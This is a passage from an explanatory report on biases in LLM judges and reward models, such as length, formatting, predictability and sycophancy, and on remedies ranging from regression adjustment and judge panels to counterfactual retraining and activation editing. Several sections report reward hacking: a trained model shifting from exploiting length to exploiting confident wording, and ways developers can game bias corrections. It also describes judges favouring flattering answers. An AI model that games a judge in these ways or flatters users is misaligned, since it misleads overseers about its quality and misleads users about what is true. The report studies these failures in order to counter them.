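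The correction made the benchmark much harder to manipulate. When one version of GPT-4 was asked to be concise or verbose, its original win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, but its corrected win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The correction raised the win rate of Claude 3 Opus, whose answers were about a third shorter than the baseline's, from 29.0% to 40.4%.

The correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking and Chatbot Arena's also rose, from 0.94 to 0.98, although with 38 models the increase could be due to chance (p = .07). Arena voters like long answers too, so matching their ranking doesn't prove that AlpacaEval measures quality. If the increase is real, it suggests that the judge's preference for length was stronger than the voters'.

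Chatbot Arena has a similar correction for its human votes. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added four features to the site's ranking formula: length and the numbers of headings, bold phrases and lists.

P(left answer wins) = logistic(β_left − β_right + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

The β terms are the models' strengths. Each z starts as the difference between the two answers' values for a style feature, divided by the sum of those values. Answers of 40 and 20 tokens give 0.33, while answers of 520 and 500 tokens give 0.02. Fitting the strengths and the γ terms together gives a ranking adjusted for style. GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of 2024, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. Length mattered far more than the other three features. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and Li, 2025)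 extended the method to emojis and emotional tone.

### Adjusting for predictability

The same subtraction works for predictability. Suppose a model wins 60% of comparisons against a baseline, and its surprise score is 0.4 nats per token lower. Suppose also that an audit of equally correct answers has found that each nat of predictability adds 0.8 to the log-odds of winning. (All three numbers are invented.)

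1. The raw log-odds are ln(0.60 ÷ 0.40) = 0.405.
2. Predictability contributes 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32.
3. Subtracting leaves 0.085, and logistic(0.085) is about 0.52.

The adjusted win rate is therefore 52%. This calculation treats every pair as having the same 0.4-nat difference. An auditor who has the individual verdicts should adjust each pair separately and then average the results, as Dubois and colleagues do.

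The adjustment overcorrects if predictable answers are also clearer. If half of the 0.8 slope reflects a reasonable preference for clear writing, the auditor should subtract only 0.16, which gives a fair win rate of 56%. If the whole slope reflects that preference, the original 60% was right. An auditor who can't tell how much of the slope reflects clarity could report the range from 52% to 60%. The experiments proposed for human raters, with rewritten answers and practical tasks, would narrow that range. Tianle Li and colleagues give a similar warning about length, since a worked explanation can make an answer both longer and better.

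People can also exploit the adjustment. Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters but left the best ones intact. The short answers lost, but the regression attributed those losses to length, which raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9% after correction. Limiting the size of the length coefficient φ reduced it to 12.2%. A developer could similarly exploit a predictability adjustment by turning weak answers into gibberish. Estimating the slope on other models' answers, and using the same slope for every model, would make this harder.

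Even a perfect adjustment for polish doesn't enable a judge to identify the true answer. On the hard questions in the four-version example, it would only reduce the polished false answer's win rate from 77% to 50%, the level of chance. The adjustment is therefore more useful for ranking models than for deciding whether a particular answer is right.

### Correcting the judge with examples

Another approach is to show the judge some of its own worst mistakes. Ohi, Kaneko and colleagues (2024), in *Likelihood-based Mitigation of Evaluation Bias in Large Language Models*, first measured how closely a judge's errors follow predictability. (Some citations spell the first author's name Oi.) Their measure is

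bias score = rank correlation between log P(text | input) and (judge's score − human score)

A positive score means the judge overrates probable text compared with people. Ohi and colleagues then looked for training examples in which the judge scored very probable text too high or improbable text too low. They put eight of these in the judge's prompt with the human scores attached. For comparison, they used eight random examples, also with human scores, so any improvement over the random examples came from the choice of examples.

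The table shows the bias scores for one task, in which a model turns database entries into English sentences.

| What the judge scored | GPT-3.5 before | GPT-3.5 after | Llama 2 13B before | Llama 2 13B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| Coverage of the data | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| Correctness | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.21 | −0.01 |
| Fluency | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
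| Overall | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.02 |

The method nearly removed Llama's overall bias but left most of GPT-3.5's. For correctness, which matters most here, GPT-3.5's improvement was not statistically significant, but the correlation between its overall scores and people's rose from 0.48 to 0.58. On a second task, correcting grammar, the bias scores fell only slightly, from 0.43 to 0.37 for GPT-3.5 and from 0.21 to 0.18 for Llama.

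The bias score has two weaknesses. It uses the probability of the whole text instead of the average per token, so a judge that scores short texts higher than people do will also appear to favour probable texts. It also treats human scores as correct, so it misses any preference for predictable text that the judge shares with people. GPT-3.5's probabilities were unavailable, so Ohi and colleagues used Llama's for both judges.

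The method adds little to each prompt when it uses single sentences, but eight long answers with expert scores would add a lot. Nobody appears to have tried the method on a current judge.

### Panels of judges

Verga and colleagues proposed replacing one large judge with several small ones from different companies. Their panel of GPT-3.5, Command R and Claude 3 Haiku agreed with annotators better than GPT-4 did on all three question collections. Its ranking of models also correlated better with Chatbot Arena's (0.92, against 0.82 for GPT-4). At 2024 prices, the panel cost between a seventh and an eighth as much as GPT-4. On one set of harder questions, each model in the panel rated its own answers more generously than the other judges did, and pooling the verdicts reduced this bias.

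Part of the panel's advantage came from GPT-4 performing poorly on a matching task. Haiku alone also beat GPT-4 on Natural Questions and TriviaQA, and it beat the panel on HotpotQA.

Averaging only cancels errors that differ between judges. Suppose each judge's score for an answer is

score = quality + t × predictability + individual error

Averaging the judges' scores shrinks their individual errors, which are as likely to be positive as negative, but it leaves t × predictability unchanged because every judge adds the same amount. A panel can therefore prefer the smoother answer more consistently than a single judge does. If two answers are equally good, every judge gives the smoother one a bonus of 0.5 points, and the individual errors have a standard deviation of 1, a single judge prefers the smoother answer 64% of the time and a panel of nine prefers it 86% of the time.

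Real judges share many of their errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this to an equivalent number of independent judges:

effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation) = 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

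If the average correlation between judges stays at 0.391, adding more judges can't make the panel equivalent to more than about 2.6 independent judges (1 ÷ 0.391). All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas nine independent judges would be expected to all fail on fewer than one. When the nine were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time. The panel scored 72.0%, compared with 71.8% for its best member. On two other collections, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. More sophisticated vote weighting barely helped.

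These figures may exaggerate how often judges share clear mistakes. The "right" label was the majority view of 100 people, and Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed. If several judges took the same reasonable minority view, they would all count as wrong. Picking the best judge after seeing the results also makes that judge look better than it is. But a separate test on pairs of chatbot answers also gave about two effective votes.

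Adding many more judges does little. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) found that 32 judges supplied between 1.97 and 2.23 effective votes by a similar measure. Choosing judges for their differences worked better, though the gain in accuracy was small. In panels of five or seven, replacing one or two of the most accurate judges with weaker ones that made different errors raised a measure of diversity by 25% to 56% and accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points. Finding the right replacements requires questions with known answers.

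Both studies show that judges from different companies often fail together. This makes a shared preference for predictable text plausible, but neither study measured one. The panel of judges that Pombal and colleagues tested was still lenient with GPT-5's faulty code, which also suggests that judges share failures.

Panels can also look better than they are when researchers measure consistency instead of accuracy. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) checked whether judges kept the same preference when the answers swapped places and whether their preferences formed a coherent ranking. A judge that always chose the smoother answer would score perfectly on both measures. Panels improved these measures by up to 15%. Having a judge write its own rubric first reduced reversals by 16.1%, but in Pombal and colleagues' tests, rubrics did no better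 than overall scores at preventing self-preference.

### Retraining reward models on altered answers

Correcting a reward model may stop a bias from reaching the models trained with it. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined five features that reward models might overvalue: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user), and vagueness.

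To vary one feature at a time, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to contain more of that feature, then rewrite the new version to remove it. They compared the two rewrites with each other, not with the original, so any general polish added by rewriting should largely cancel. For each feature, people compared 100 pairs, with three votes per pair. The researchers gave the same pairs to four reward models and three model judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet).

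The reward models' preferences differed from the human majority's on 39.4% of pairs. The rate was more than half for jargon and vagueness, but only about 13% for lists, which people also liked. Across the five features, having more of a feature correlated at +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's. The three model judges chose the sycophantic version about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

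The reward models' training data contained some of these preferences in weaker form. When only one of two answers had a list, the answer with the list was preferred 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. A reward model could have learned from this to treat lists and jargon as signs of quality, although the data don't prove that the preferences arose this way.

To correct the reward models, Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs in which neither answer had the feature, added it to the rejected answer, and trained the models to keep rejecting that answer. They mixed in ordinary Chatbot Arena comparisons to keep the models from changing too much. The table shows how often the models disagreed with people before and after this training.

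| Feature | Change in disagreement with people |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 points |
| Jargon | −17.1 points |
| Length | −3.4 points |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 points |
| Lists | +4.7 points |

Average disagreement fell to 32.5%, and scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed. With 100 pairs per feature, the three smaller changes could be noise. But overcorrection would explain the last two, because before the extra training the models favored lists about as much as people did, and sycophancy somewhat less. The method also makes overcorrection more likely, since the feature always appears in the losing answer. Adding it to the winning answer equally often would train a model to ignore the feature rather than penalize it.

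The five features do not include ease of reading. Jargon and padding usually make text harder to read, so the reward models' preference for them is not a preference for text that people find easy to read. A developer could adapt the method by rewriting answers to be more or less predictable without changing their claims. The true answer would be the preferred one in every pair, and it would be the more predictable one in half of them.

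### Biases that persist

Retraining is not always necessary. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, in *One Bias After Another*, corrected finished reward models by editing their internal activations, the lists of numbers a model computes while reading an answer. They averaged the activations for long correct answers and for short correct answers, and took the difference as a direction *p* that represents length. They then removed that direction from the activations *h* for every new answer:

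h_corrected = h − (p · h) p

The dot product p · h measures how far the activations point in the length direction. The edit needs few labelled examples but requires access to the model's internals.

In an older reward model, the correction reduced the correlation between reward and length from 0.61 to 0.07. Developers had trained several newer models not to reward long-windedness, and these sometimes scored a concise wrong answer higher than a long correct one. The correction reduced that bias too, but it did not make the models much better at finding correct answers. When a reward model picked the best of 64 answers to school maths problems, average accuracy rose only from 62.1% to 62.8%.

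The method could also reduce a bias toward confident wording. Starting a correct answer with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" lowered the reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. After the correction, the models still preferred direct answers on questions they had judged correctly, but preferred hedged answers on questions they had misjudged.

The method did not work well for sycophancy. Fein and colleagues used only questions that a reward model could answer correctly on its own, then added a user's wrong suggestion. The five models agreed with the suggestion between 24% and 63% of the time. Removing the direction for agreement also made the models less likely to agree with users who were right.

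The bias closest to a preference for predictable text also remains unsolved. Fein and colleagues measured how probable each answer was under one language model compared with nine others, and correlated this with the reward. The correlation averaged only about 0.1 in magnitude, but it reached 0.2 to 0.4 for particular pairs of reward model and language model, positive for some and negative for others. Because the measure subtracts how probable the answer is under the other models, it detects a preference for one model's style but not for text that is predictable under all of them. It also doesn't control for answer quality. Fein and colleagues argue that this bias can't be removed using a single direction, because it is entangled with content and varies between prompts.

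The affected reward models include the Skywork model that scored very well on RM-Bench when the wrong answer had the richer style. A reward model that resists elaborate formatting can therefore still have other biases.

### When one bias replaces another

A correction can also lead a model to learn a different shortcut. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model with the Skywork reward model and subtracted a penalty from the reward for every token. With the largest penalty, the average answer shrank from 204 tokens to 170. But the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy unchanged, so the penalty caused both changes.

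Lamparth and colleagues conclude that training moved from exploiting length to exploiting confidence. A simpler possibility is that hedges and explanations take up space, so a model trained to be brief drops them. Either way, a developer who measured only length would have called the correction a success. Developers would need to check a penalty on predictability just as carefully, since a model could avoid it by using odd words or stating improbable facts.

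Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no score calculated on a fixed set of answers can always distinguish a successful correction from a harmful one, because the outcome also depends on the model being trained. The proof uses a simplified setting and doesn't show how often the problem occurs, but the result has practical support. One published length correction cut the overall correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04, yet some reward models became more biased among answers to the same prompt, which are the answers a reward model has to compare.

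Tests made only of difficult cases can also mislead. *BiasReducer* (2026) introduces 1,000 pairs of answers in which people preferred the shorter one, even though the other was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much formatting. A reward model that always chose the shorter answer would score 100%, so the test needs a matching set in which people preferred the longer answer.

A developer should therefore use the corrected reward model to select answers or train a model, then measure the resulting answers' accuracy, length, confidence and agreement with users. Repeating this with a second starting model would show whether the result depends on the model being trained.

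### Choosing a remedy

The remedies in this table can be combined, and checking should come first wherever it is possible.

| Remedy | What it removes | What it costs | How it fails | Test that it worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running tests | The effect of prose on whether code passes | Writing thorough tests | Bad programs pass weak tests | Results on hidden tests |
| Reference answers | Most of the judge's freedom to decide what is correct | An expert answer for each question | Extra false claims pass and unusual correct answers fail | Agreement with experts on answers that include planted errors |
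| Checking claims against sources | Much of the effect of prose on factual verdicts | Search and reading time for every claim | The source is missing or wrong | False positive rate on planted errors, plus the share of true answers rejected |
| Regression adjustment | The average advantage of a measured feature | Token probabilities and pairs of equally correct answers | It penalises clear writing, and developers can game it | Rewording an answer without changing its claims or clarity barely moves its score |
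| Corrective examples in the prompt | Some overrating of probable text | Human scores and longer prompts | The judge copies human biases | Lower bias score and better accuracy on new answers |
| Panel of judges | Errors that differ between judges | Several verdicts per answer | Shared tastes and mistakes survive | Better accuracy than the best single judge, chosen on separate questions |
| Counterfactual training | A reward model's liking for a chosen feature | Rewritten answers and retraining | The model learns to dislike the feature | Four-version test before and after |
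| Editing activations | Simple biases such as length | Access to the model's internals and a small labelled set | Sycophancy and other entangled biases remain | Accuracy of the answers it selects, with other features measured too |
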